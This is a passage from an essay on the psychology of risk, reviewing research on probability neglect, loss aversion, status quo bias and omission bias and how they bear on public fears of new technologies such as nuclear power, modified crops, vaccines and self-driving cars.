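Sunstein also cites a study in rural Kenya and Malawi, where people worried more about catching HIV if they knew at least one person who was very concerned about AIDS. He attributes this to availability, but the researchers did not, and the result would look the same if people had learned about the risk from well-informed friends. His other example is from the United States, where public concern usually follows real changes in a danger. In the 1970s and 1980s, however, concern about herpes, teenage suicide and AIDS jumped without a matching change in the problem. These jumps are better evidence of distortion, but they are exceptions, which suggests that vivid cases mislead the public only occasionally.

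### How large the distortion is, and in which direction

Researchers can trace a small distortion in how people judge familiar causes of death to drama or news coverage, perhaps one or two places in a ranking of 41 causes. People make much larger errors about particular causes, but vividness doesn't explain them consistently. For example, most people consider breast cancer a dramatic way to die, yet the German students estimated its death toll at less than a quarter of the true figure.

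Most of the large errors were also underestimates. The students overestimated deaths from floods by 30 and from car accidents by about 5,500, but underestimated deaths from heart disease by about 360,000. Noise and a reluctance to write down very large numbers probably explain part of this. Even so, the results don't suggest that the public is generally too frightened. The insurance data don't suggest this either. Many people who live near rivers go without insurance until a flood reminds them of the danger, and even then coverage rises only modestly.

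However, the studies of death tolls hardly cover Sunstein's main examples, which are nuclear accidents, new chemicals and genetically modified crops. Almost nobody has lost a relative to a nuclear meltdown or a catastrophe caused by AI, so almost anyone who judged such dangers only by the people they know would feel safe. Those who are afraid must be relying on something else, such as news reports, vivid images or an argument they find convincing. The media may therefore matter more for these dangers than for heart disease or homicide, but asking people to estimate annual deaths from familiar causes can't show whether this is true.

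## Does strong emotion make people ignore probability?

To detect probability neglect, researchers have to tell people the odds, vary them and see whether people's answers change less when the outcome is frightening. Asking people to estimate death tolls would miss the traveller who knows that her flight has a one in ten million chance of crashing and cancels anyway, because her estimate is correct.

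### The shock and the fine

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people to imagine an experiment that might give them a painful but not dangerous electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Some read that the chance of a shock was 1 per cent, and others that it was 99 per cent. Other participants answered the same question about a $20 penalty.

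The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 when its chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent. For the shock, the median rose from $7 to $10 over the same range. Making the bad outcome 99 times as likely multiplied the median payment by 18 for the penalty, but only by about 1.4 for the shock.

People's ranking of the two outcomes also reversed as the probability changed. When the outcome was almost certain, they would pay less to avoid the shock than the penalty, so they seem to have thought the shock less bad. When the outcome was unlikely, they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the penalty. People can't have both preferences if they give a probability the same weight for every outcome. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the weight depends on how strongly people feel about the outcome. They called outcomes that evoke strong feelings, such as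 shocks, "affect-rich", and those that evoke weaker feelings, such as small sums of money, "affect-poor".

### Measuring the neglect

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of choice, offers a way to measure the difference. In this model, people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight *w*(*p*) instead of by its probability *p*. One common formula for the weight is:

*w*(*p*) = δ*p*^γ / (δ*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)

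The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how sensitive people are to differences in probability. The parameter δ raises or lowers all the weights, and a higher δ means more risk aversion when the outcomes are losses. If γ and δ are both 1, the weight equals the probability. The medians from the shock experiment give a rough value for γ.

1. Set δ to 1, and assume that people pay in proportion to *w*(*p*).
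2. At a 99 per cent chance, the weight is 0.99^γ / (0.99^γ + 0.01^γ). At a 1 per cent chance, it is 0.01^γ divided by the same sum.
3. Dividing the first weight by the second gives (0.99 / 0.01)^γ, or 99^γ. This should equal the ratio of the two payments.
4. For the penalty, 99^γ = 18, so γ = ln 18 / ln 99, or about 0.63.
5. For the shock, 99^γ = 10/7, so γ is about 0.08.

With these values, a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 gets a weight of 0.05, while a 1 per cent chance of a shock gets 0.41. Complete neglect would be a γ of 0, which would give every probability between 0 and 1 the same weight. People would then care only whether the shock was impossible, possible or certain.

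Two payments can't determine both parameters, however. The shock medians would fit equally well if γ stayed at 0.63 and δ rose from 1 to about 42. That value is extreme, but it shows that dread could increase the weight of any chance of a shock without changing γ. The experiment is also limited because nobody received a shock and each person saw only one probability, which makes it harder to judge whether 1 per cent is a lot or a little.

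### The replication that failed

Rottenstreich and Hsee expected the same pattern for pleasant outcomes. In their first study, people chose between cash and a kiss from a favourite film star. They preferred the cash when the prize was certain but the kiss when winning was unlikely.

In 2018 Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many places, tested this prediction and found a very small effect in the opposite direction. Uncertainty made the kiss slightly less attractive compared with the cash. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, gives the effect as *d* = −0.08, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.13 to −0.03.

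*Money does not stink* (von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne, 2020) identifies the failed replication as one of Study 1, not of the shock experiment, which was Study 3. The failure still weakens the theory, which predicted the results of both studies. A defender could reply that the film star's kiss no longer excited people, but would need evidence that their feelings had changed.

### A gruesome description of cancer

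To test his idea on a danger that governments regulate, Sunstein's 2002 article on probability neglect asked law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. Some students read only that the arsenic could cause cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. The students chose one of seven amounts: $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, or $800 or more.

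In Chicago, the median payments after the plain description were $100 for the larger risk and $25 for the smaller one. After the gruesome description, both medians were $100. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report that the sample was too small for firm conclusions. They repeated the experiment with 67 people at Harvard Law School in 2008:

| Risk eliminated | Plain description: mean (median) | Gruesome description: mean (median) |
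|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100), 20 people | $250 ($100), 13 people |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25), 19 people | $211 ($200), 15 people |

A tenfold increase in risk raised the mean payment about fourfold after the plain description, but by less than a fifth after the gruesome one. The gruesome description more than tripled the mean payment for the smaller risk and barely changed the payment for the larger one. If it had only made the cancer seem worse, it should have multiplied both payments by about the same amount. Applying the weighting formula to these means, again with δ at 1, gives a γ of about 0.6 for the plain description and 0.1 for the gruesome one. These values are close to those for the penalty and the shock, though with 13 to 20 people in each group the agreement may be partly luck.

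Zeckhauser and Sunstein add that the students who read the gruesome description paid more to eliminate the *smaller* risk. This is true of the medians but not the means, and they acknowledge that the difference was far from significant.

The list of amounts may also have exaggerated the neglect. If eliminating one expected death is worth about $5 million, as in Hamilton and Viscusi's research, then eliminating a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death is worth $5, but the smallest payment above zero was $25. The list can't explain why the two descriptions produced different results, since both groups chose from it, but a limited budget might. Students who could spare about $250 for safer water could have offered little more to eliminate the larger risk, however gruesome the cancer. No student saw both descriptions, so the experiment can't show whether students would have kept their answers after comparing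 the two.

### Anger and terrorism

Emotions other than fear, such as outrage, may also make people ignore probability. Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite a 1998 study by Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman, who compared radiation from nuclear waste with radiation from radon, a gas that collects in basements. People reacted the same way to a nuclear waste risk of 1 in 100,000 as to one of 1 in 1,000,000, but they distinguished between different levels of risk from radon. Outrage had almost as much effect on their reactions as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

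But people who are outraged about nuclear waste may still understand the odds. They may object to someone having put the waste there, and want compensation regardless of how likely it is to hurt them. Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention this possibility in a note. If it is right, the study mostly shows that people care who caused a risk, and Kahan and Slovic would regard that concern as a value.

An older finding about flight insurance is harder to explain as an expression of values. Johnson and colleagues reported in 1993 that people would pay more for insurance against losses from "terrorism" than against losses from all causes. The second policy covers everything the first does, so it can't be worth less. Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest that the word "terrorism" evokes vivid images or outrage that interfere with people's judgment about probability.

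The mistake people made in the insurance study could have been an availability error or probability neglect, because the question did not state any odds. To separate the two, researchers would have to state the probability of a loss under each policy and see whether people still paid more for the narrower one.

### Is it emotion, or the lack of a price?

In 2010, McGraw, Shafir and Todorov proposed another explanation of the shock experiment. People can multiply a $20 penalty by its odds, but a shock has no dollar amount to multiply. People may therefore use probabilities less when an outcome has no price, even if they feel calm about it.

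Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, describe an experiment in which McGraw and his colleagues asked people first to price an item and then to value a gamble for it. These people were as sensitive to probability as they were with money, but the items were consumer goods, which evoke much less feeling than a shock.

In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) developed a better comparison. They asked students how much they would pay to avoid each of twelve side effects of a medicine, including fever, insomnia and memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs that might cause these side effects, and between pairs of gambles that might cost them the amounts they had named. Suter and colleagues used the same method with 82 students at the University of Basel, who each made 44 choices between drugs and 44 matching choices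 about money. All the choices were hypothetical.

Suppose a student would pay 15 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 20 to avoid diarrhoea. Drug A has a 15 per cent chance of causing fever, and drug B has a 10 per cent chance of causing diarrhoea.

- The expected loss from drug A is 0.15 × 15, or 2.25 francs. For drug B it is 0.10 × 20, or 2.00 francs. A student who compares expected losses chooses drug B.
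- The worst that drug A can do is cause fever, which the student minds less than diarrhoea. A student who compares only the worst outcomes chooses drug A, and would do so even if the fever were almost certain.

The second student is following minimax, which psychologists use here to describe how people choose when they know the odds.

The students' choices between drugs matched their choices between the equivalent sums of money only 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They were also less likely to choose the option with the smaller expected loss when the outcomes were side effects than when they were sums of money.

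### Distorted weights or no weights

The students may have chosen differently because they gave the odds of a side effect distorted weights, as Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed. Or they may have ignored the odds and followed minimax, as in Sunstein's account.

Pachur and colleagues first compared minimax with a simple expected-value calculation. In one of their studies, minimax better described the choices of 5 per cent of students when the outcomes were money and 45 per cent when they were side effects. In another, the figures were 21 and 76 per cent. But expected value was a weak comparison, because someone who exaggerates small probabilities will often depart from it without ignoring the odds. When the researchers replaced it with prospect theory and pooled the students' choices, neither model was clearly better at describing the choices about side effects.

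Suter and colleagues collected enough choices from each student to compare how well minimax and prospect theory described that student. Among students who saw the side effects without prices, prospect theory best described the choices about money of 95 per cent, and minimax those of none. For choices about side effects, minimax best described 31 per cent of these students and prospect theory 29 per cent. Neither described the other 40 per cent better than random guessing would. So some people seem to ignore probability when an outcome is upsetting, but they were a minority in this experiment.

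Half of the students saw the price they had named printed beside each side effect. Seeing the prices didn't make them treat side effects more like money, as it should have if McGraw, Shafir and Todorov were right. Minimax described the choices of 22.5 per cent of these students and prospect theory those of 32.5 per cent, and neither figure differed significantly from the one for students who saw no prices. The lack of a number therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason that people choose differently about side effects and money.

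Fitting prospect theory to the choices of the group without prices gave an average γ of 0.49 for money and 0.34 for side effects, and an average δ of 1.72 for money and 5.58 for side effects. With these averages, the formula gives a 1 per cent chance a weight of 0.15 for a money loss and 0.54 for a side effect. The differences in both parameters support the idea that people give more weight to any chance of an upsetting outcome and also distinguish less between one chance and another. The students differed greatly, though, so the averages are a poor guide to any one of them.

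Pachur and colleagues also checked whether students looked at the odds at all, by having 96 of them click boxes on a screen to reveal outcomes and probabilities. For each money problem, students opened outcome boxes 5.6 times on average and probability boxes 5.5 times. For side effects, the averages fell to 4.5 and 4.0, so students paid less attention to probability when the outcome was upsetting, but they still checked it. Even students whose choices best fitted minimax looked at probabilities 4.4 times per problem, compared with 5.2 for those who followed expected value. They may have looked at the probabilities and then disregarded them, but "neglect" seems too strong a word for what most students did.

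The method depends on the prices being right. In the example, a student who actually minded diarrhoea as much as losing 23 francs would face an expected loss of 2.30 francs from drug B. She would be right to choose drug A, but the researchers would count her choice as evidence for minimax. To check for this problem, they looked at the money gambles alone, where prices were not in doubt. The average γ was 0.42 for sums people found less upsetting to lose and 0.23 for sums they found more upsetting. This supports the role of emotion, although the more upsetting sums were also much larger.

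Brain imaging gives some indirect support. Suter, Pachur and colleagues (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, scanned 23 people in Oslo during similar choices and again found that probabilities mattered less in choices about side effects than in choices about money. Brain regions that were more active during the money choices also tracked the weight people gave to probabilities. That would fit a switch away from calculation in the side-effect choices, but it is hard to infer what someone is thinking from which brain regions are active.

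### Bad smells and other real consequences

People may be careless about odds when nothing will happen to them, so von Helversen and colleagues used unpleasant smells, including old socks, sweat and faeces. Sixty students in Geneva smelled eight odours and named a price for avoiding another minute of each. They then chose one gamble from each pair of odour gambles and each matching pair of money gambles, knowing that one of their decisions would be carried out.

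The researchers analysed the choices of 48 students and excluded the other twelve, who had not named enough different prices above zero. In each pair, one option had a worse but less likely outcome. Students chose that option 72 per cent of the time for money and 56 per cent for odours. Random answers can't easily explain the difference, because they would have moved every choice towards an even split, but the students avoided the worse outcome more often for odours in nearly every pair.

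By avoiding the worst smell, students had also accepted a higher chance of smelling something bad. Of the 35 students for whom an odour gamble was carried out, 11 lost and had to smell the odour or pay to avoid it, compared with only one loss among the 18 students with a money gamble.

The weighting curve for odours was flatter than the curve for money, as expected, but it resembled the curves that other researchers usually report for money. The students were unusually sensitive to probability in the money gambles, possibly because each student saw only a few sums. In this experiment, then, students were less sensitive to probability for odours than for money, but they did not come close to ignoring it.

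Earlier experiments with real outcomes have had mixed results. Von Helversen and colleagues count four with results similar to those of the hypothetical studies, two that found no difference and one that found the opposite. In one of the four, people who could see and smell freshly baked cookies were equally willing to gamble for them at high and low odds, but another team failed to replicate this. Two experiments by Gregory Berns and colleagues are especially relevant because they used real electric shocks. Participants weighted probabilities much as people usually do with money. The experiments had no money group for comparison, and participants learned the result after every choice, so they may have become used to the shocks. Still, these experiments make it hard to treat the $7 and $10 medians as typical of how people respond to pain.

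### When feelings change the estimate

Emotion can also affect how large people think a risk is. Melissa Finucane and colleagues proposed in 2000 that people use an *affect heuristic*, judging a technology's risks and benefits partly by how they feel about it. Someone who dislikes nuclear power will tend to think it is dangerous and not very useful. This differs from probability neglect because the person does form a view about the risk.

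*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the main experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a text about only the risks or only the benefits, such as one saying that the risks were high, and rated both again.

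Reading that the risks were high lowered people's rating of the benefits by about one point on average, and reading that the risks were low raised it by 0.7. Reading that the benefits were high lowered the rating of the risks by 0.6, but reading that the benefits were low did not raise it. This last result is hard to explain by emotion alone, because bad news about benefits should also make people like a technology less and so rate its risks higher.

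The replication supports an important part of Sunstein's account. People who learn that a technology is dangerous lower their opinion of its benefits, even though they have learned nothing new about those benefits. This would make it easier to overlook what people lose when the technology is restricted. But Efendic and colleagues warn that neither they nor Finucane showed that feelings cause the effect. People may associate "risky" with bad and "beneficial" with good, or they might reason that a useful technology would not have become so common if it were very dangerous. The change was also only about a point, small enough that people could still see both risks and benefits.

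### From side effects to public policy

Zeckhauser and Sunstein move quickly from these experiments to plane crashes, terrorist attacks and environmental catastrophes, but most of the experiments involved much larger probabilities. The drug studies used chances between 0.3 and 100 per cent, and the odour study between 2 and 99 per cent. A regulator, by contrast, may have to decide whether to reduce a risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. Of the experiments described here, only those on arsenic and nuclear waste covered such small risks, and the arsenic experiment had few participants. Even people who read the plain description of cancer didn't respond in proportion to the risk, so some insensitivity to tiny probabilities probably has little to do with strong emotion.

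The emotions were also much milder than the fear of a nuclear meltdown. In the Basel experiment with 82 participants, students rated how upsetting the side effects would be at 6.3 out of 10, and the equivalent payments at 5.7. Stronger fear might make people ignore the odds more completely. But the gap between the ratings is so small that something else about side effects may have contributed to the difference in choices.

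In most of these experiments, the researchers told people the odds, but a resident who demands the closure of a nuclear plant may never have heard an official estimate, or may not believe it. Researchers studying public fears would have to ask her what she thinks the chance is, and then whether she would still want the plant closed if the chance were ten times lower.

Probability neglect doesn't by itself explain which dangers people fear. Someone who pictures a patient killed by a bad medicine may ignore how unlikely that is, but so may someone who pictures a patient dying while waiting for a good one. Either person can become too cautious as a result. To explain why the public fears only the first death, Sunstein also needs availability or some other process that keeps the second out of mind.

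Probability neglect may explain why people want to eliminate a risk instead of reducing it. In the shock experiment, the median payment fell only from $10 to $7 when the chance fell from 99 to 1 per cent. People therefore seem to value this reduction at $3, but getting rid of the last 1 per cent at $7. For the $20 penalty, the corresponding amounts are $17 and $1. The payments came from separate groups, so these differences are only suggestive. But Zeckhauser and Sunstein also conclude in a note that people who neglect probability will respond *too little* to a reduction in a large risk. Someone who dreads a nuclear accident might place little value on a design that makes one ten times less likely, yet pay a great deal to close the plant.

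Presenting the odds differently might help. Suter and colleagues suggest that doctors and officials use pictures to draw people's attention to probabilities, but their experiment did not test this. In the research on nuclear waste and radon, explaining the risks by comparing them with normal levels reduced the effect of outrage only modestly.

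## Loss aversion, status quo bias and omission bias toward new technologies

Loss aversion, status quo bias and omission bias might explain why people usually fear harm from a new drug more than harm from its delay. Sunstein relies on the first two, which are related and give a technology's harms more weight than the benefits people would miss without it. Omission bias makes people judge a death that the technology causes as worse than one it could have prevented.

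### A good bet that people refuse

Prospect theory includes a formula for loss aversion. If *x* is an outcome measured from the reference point, which is usually a person's present situation, the most common version gives its value as:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^α for a gain, and *v*(*x*) = −λ(−*x*)^α for a loss

The exponent α is usually below 1, so each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. The loss aversion coefficient λ measures how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 and λ at 2.25, and many researchers still use these figures. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) points out that these estimates came from 25 graduate students who had no money at stake.

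Suppose a farmer is considering a genetically modified rice seed.

1. The seed has an even chance of earning him $150 more this season than his present seed or $100 less. The expected gain is 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100, or $25.
2. The value of the possible gain is 150^0.88, or 82.2.
3. The value of the possible loss is −2.25 × 100^0.88, or −129.5.
4. If he weights each outcome by its probability, the new seed is worth 0.5 × 82.2 − 0.5 × 129.5, or −23.6. Keeping his present seed is worth 0, so he refuses the new one.

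If he had always grown the modified seed, switching to the ordinary seed would give him an even chance of losing $150 or gaining $100, which he would value at −63.7. He therefore keeps whichever seed he starts with.

But he would accept the modified seed in the first case if λ were below about 1.43. Loss aversion can therefore explain his refusal only if the actual λ is large enough.

### How large is loss aversion?

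Researchers often estimate λ from small bets. In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) asked 360 recent car buyers whether they would accept a series of coin tosses. Each toss paid €6 for a win and cost €2 to €7 for a loss. Someone who accepted a possible loss of €2 but refused one of €3 had a λ of 6/3, or 2.

Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. In the published version of their paper, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, the mean is 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Lukasz Walasek and colleagues got a much lower average, 1.31, when they re-analysed the raw data from 17 articles with a single model. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), Yechiam and Zeif re-analysed Brown and colleagues' data. They found a λ of only 1.07, not significantly different from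 1, for bets with equal gains and losses that researchers had not arranged in order.

The smallest gain for which the farmer would accept an even chance of losing $100 depends greatly on the estimate used. The table shows approximate values, with α kept at 0.88.

| Source of the estimate | λ | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | $251 |
| Brown and colleagues, published mean | 1.955 | $214 |
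| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | $136 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | $108 |

Experimental design may explain part of the disagreement. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, varied the range of gains and losses that people saw. Depending on the range, people were loss averse, neutral, or more sensitive to gains than to losses. Walasek and Stewart suggest that people judge an amount by comparing it with others they have seen, so a loss of $10 seems large among losses of up to $20, while a gain of $10 seems small among gains of up to $40.

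Gal and Rucker (2017) went further in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, concluding from a review of the evidence that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains do. In many experiments people can either accept a bet or do nothing, so they may refuse simply because they have no strong reason to act. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, describes studies in which people had to choose between two options, such as a certain $0 and an even chance of winning or losing $10. People in these studies showed little loss aversion unless the stakes were large.

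Mrkva and colleagues defended loss aversion with five samples totalling 17,720 people, including more than 3,000 millionaires, and found it at every level of knowledge and experience, even with small stakes. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, also thought Gal and Rucker had overstated their conclusion, but considered the broader message worthwhile. But Chapman and Snowberg (2025), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, found in three representative American surveys, with 3,000 people and real money, that about half the population would accept bets with a possible loss and a negative expected value. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may be why studies of university students find so much of it.

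Loss aversion therefore seems real for many people in many settings, but Sunstein can't treat it as a constant across the whole public. A λ of 2.25 is probably too high for most purposes. Nearly all of this research concerns money, and a frightening harm to health could weigh more heavily than a loss of a few euros.

Mrkva and colleagues found that car buyers who knew more about fuel economy were less loss averse about it, but not about comfort or other features. People know least about the newest technologies, so loss aversion could be strongest there and weaken as they learn. However, *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (2026) reports that loss aversion increased with market experience among business owners and managers whose firms might not survive their losses.

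### Preferring what is already there

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser first demonstrated status quo bias experimentally in 1988. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of their questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. One question, about which risks to guard against, asked how a highway safety commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. Some participants saw four possible divisions, such as 70 per cent for cars and 30 per cent for roads. Others saw the same four but also read that one was the commission's current policy.

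Presenting a division as the current policy, rather than as a change, multiplied the odds that people would choose it by about 2.5 or more. Xiao and colleagues also found support for the bias in questions about investments and college jobs, but little or none in a question about the colour of a new car.

The failure with car colours suggests why people may prefer the status quo. Changing a colour before delivery costs almost nothing, and the buyer knows what he will get, whereas changing jobs may mean moving house and discovering that the new job is worse. Xiao and colleagues suggest that participants may have considered such trouble and uncertainty even though the questions did not mention them. In the safety question, participants could also have assumed that the commission had good reasons for its current budget. If so, their choices may have been sensible given how little information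 they had.

Evidence from real decisions has similar problems but shows how large the effect can be. When Pennsylvania drivers could lower their insurance bill by giving up part of their right to sue after an accident, 75 per cent kept the full right. In New Jersey, where drivers had to pay extra for the full right, only 20 per cent bought it. Differences between the two states might explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

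Loss aversion could produce status quo bias, since any change involves giving something up. Gal and Rucker think inertia is often a better explanation. They gave people a pen or a chocolate bar and offered to exchange it for the other, and people tended to keep what they had. But when people had to choose explicitly between keeping the first item and taking the second, about the same share chose the pen whichever item they had started with. Collins notes that this wording may have changed people's reference point, so the experiment does not rule out loss aversion. *The Loss of Loss Aversion: Paying Attention to Reference Points* (2018) makes the related point that people may use reference points other than the status quo, and several at once.

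If people favoured the status quo only out of inertia, they would stop favouring it when they had to make a choice, whereas loss aversion could still influence them. People who vote in a referendum have to choose, and in 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. Inertia alone can't explain their vote, but they may have been loss averse or may have thought the risks not worth taking.

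### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

Someone who only wanted the child to survive would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000 children. Many participants set their limit well below that, at about 5 deaths per 10,000 on average. A country that reasoned this way would reject a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000. Among a million children, 1,000 would then die of the flu instead of 600 from the vaccine.

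Participants were even more reluctant to vaccinate when they read that the vaccine killed only children in a risk group and that no test could identify those children. The overall chance of death was the same, so the information should have made no difference. It would normally be sensible to find out whether a child belonged to the group, and Ritov and Baron thought people were following this rule even though they had no way to find out. Their interpretation may also apply to new technologies, because people often know that a question has an answer that nobody has found yet.

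In 2003, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued that the earlier studies had not shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias. In their own experiment, a clear majority chose to vaccinate when the vaccine was exactly as dangerous as the disease. They also argued that the measures in earlier studies had exaggerated how common opposition to vaccination was. In their data, people tried to avoid the choice they expected to regret, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Baron and Ritov responded in 2004 with new experiments that again found omission bias on average, but with large differences between people.

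The evidence for omission bias is stronger for blame than for decisions. In a scenario by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match and knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing as the opponent orders it. A preregistered replication by Jamison, Yay and Feldman in 2020 confirmed that people judge the recommendation more harshly than the silence. A 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples by Yeung, Yay and Feldman found a moderate average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, and the meta-analysis found some signs of publication bias.

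Given these results, an official who approves new medicines may expect the public to blame her more for a death from a drug she approved than for a death while a drug awaits approval, even if she counts the two equally herself. Strict testing would then protect her career, whatever its effect on patients.

Calling this a bias also requires a moral judgment. Many philosophers hold that killing is worse than letting die, and someone who agrees may understand the numbers and still reject the vaccine. But this distinction is harder to apply to a parent or a government with a duty to protect children. A parent who refuses the vaccine leaves the child more likely to die, and the child gains nothing from the parent not having caused the death.

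### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a way to detect status quo bias. The test is to ask people who think that increasing some quantity would be bad whether decreasing it would be good. If they think a decrease would also be bad, they should explain why the present level is better than a higher or lower one. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord say, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. They applied the test to human intelligence, but it also works for automated driving.

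1. The quantity is the share of driving that software does. Cars with automatic emergency braking already leave a small part of it to software. A critic opposes a plan to raise the share to half.
2. We ask whether she would lower the share by removing automatic braking from the cars that have it. If she would, she consistently prefers human drivers, and the test finds no sign of bias.
3. If she would not, she has to explain why the present share is about right. The share has been rising, so a critic who always defended the present share would have defended a different one ten years ago.
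4. She may have a good explanation. Emergency braking helps a driver who is paying attention, while software that does half the driving may make people stop paying attention. This reason doesn't depend on which share happens to be the present one.

Bostrom and Ord added a *double* reversal test for people who reject change in both directions. Suppose a critic opposes letting software do half the driving in a country with 1,000 road deaths a year. Then an illness slows drivers' reactions and would raise deaths to 1,500. The software would keep deaths at 1,000, and the critic agrees to it. Years later, doctors cure the illness. Deaths will fall to 700 if the software stays and remain at 1,000 if the country removes it. If the critic now wants to keep the software, she prefers the arrangement she originally rejected.

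The critic can still reply that the situation has changed. The country has already paid the *transition costs* of buying new cars and retraining drivers, which still lay ahead at the start. Bostrom and Ord accept transition costs as a legitimate reason for resisting change, but point out that these costs usually arise only once, while the benefits may last. The critic has also now seen the software work for years, whereas at the start she had only a forecast.

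The test also works poorly when the objection is to the method. Someone who opposes genetically modified rice because companies would control the seed may be happy for rice to contain more vitamins, so asking her about lower vitamin levels would reveal nothing about why she objects. Sometimes the present level is best, because people have adjusted it carefully or because other things depend on it. The test therefore gives a reason to ask for an explanation but can't prove that someone is biased.

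### When waiting is worth more than acting

An unbiased decision-maker may reject a technology for now because waiting keeps options open. Suppose the farmer's new seed is equally likely to be good, earning him $150 more each season, or bad, earning him $100 less. He plans to farm for ten seasons and cares only about his expected earnings.

- If he plants it now and can never go back, perhaps because the new rice spreads through his fields, his expected gain is 0.5 × $1,500 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $250.
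- If he waits a season while a neighbour tries it, he can adopt it only if it is good. He gives up one season's benefit, and his expected gain is 0.5 × 9 × $150, or $675.
- If he plants it now but can go back after one bad season, his expected gain is 0.5 × $1,500 − 0.5 × $100, or $700.

A farmer offered a new seed with a positive expected return should wait if the decision is irreversible and go ahead if it is reversible. An observer who only sees him refuse the seed can't tell whether he is sensibly waiting or is loss averse. If the farmer then learns that he can switch back, he should accept the seed if he was keeping his options open, but he may still refuse if he dislikes any loss.

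This argument supports waiting only if someone learns something in the meantime. If every farmer waits for a neighbour to try the seed, nobody learns whether it is good. A ban that also stops field trials keeps the option open but prevents the learning that is the main reason to wait.

### The same biases protect old dangers

Loss aversion and status quo bias favour whatever people are used to, even if it is dangerous. A much lower speed limit would save some of the tens of thousands of Americans who die on the roads each year, but drivers would experience it as a loss of time they now have. We would therefore expect strict precaution against new risks and too little action on old ones. Xiao and colleagues similarly suggest that status quo bias may help explain why new policies in general are hard to establish and old ones hard to abolish.

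The slow responses to asbestos and tobacco fit this prediction, since both were established industries by the time researchers understood the harm. So does the rough acceptance of handguns that Fox-Glassman and Weber found. During the long halt in nuclear construction after Three Mile Island, American utilities kept running most of their existing reactors. Dread of nuclear power would seem to count against old reactors as much as new ones. Cost may be a better explanation, however, since running a finished reactor is much cheaper than building a new one.

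Other cases don't fit. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close reactors that had supplied electricity for decades, and it shut the last of them in 2023. The waste at Love Canal had been in the ground for more than 20 years when new information about it alarmed residents. People can therefore stop accepting an established danger when a dramatic event makes them notice it, which is closer to what availability predicts.

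The effect of omission bias on a new technology depends on whether officials must act to allow it or to stop it. In the United States, a new medicine can't go on sale until the government approves it, so it stays off the market if officials do nothing. Many consumer products need no such approval and can be sold unless officials intervene. An official who is reluctant to cause harm by acting would therefore block new medicines but leave these products alone. Status quo bias would count against both, since both change what people are used to. Comparing technologies that need approval with those that don't could help researchers tell the two biases apart.

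### Vaccines, modified food and self-driving cars

Research on actual technologies has only partly separated these biases from reasonable caution. In 1994 David Asch and colleagues reported a survey of parents about the whooping cough vaccine. Parents who had not vaccinated their children were more likely to show omission bias in a hypothetical question, and more likely to believe that the vaccine was more dangerous than going without it. A parent who believes that has a reason to refuse the vaccine even without omission bias. The survey can't show whether the belief came before the refusal, because someone who has already refused a vaccine has a motive to think it dangerous.

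Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin tried to separate opposition to genetically modified food from beliefs about its risks. In a 2016 survey of Americans, 64 per cent opposed such food, and 71 per cent of these opponents agreed that it should be prohibited whatever its risks and benefits. Taken literally, this answer fits neither loss aversion nor caution about the unfamiliar, since a large enough benefit would outweigh a loss and good evidence of safety would satisfy a cautious person. Some opponents may object on moral grounds or prefer natural food. But people convinced that the food is harmful may find it hard to answer as though the risks were small.

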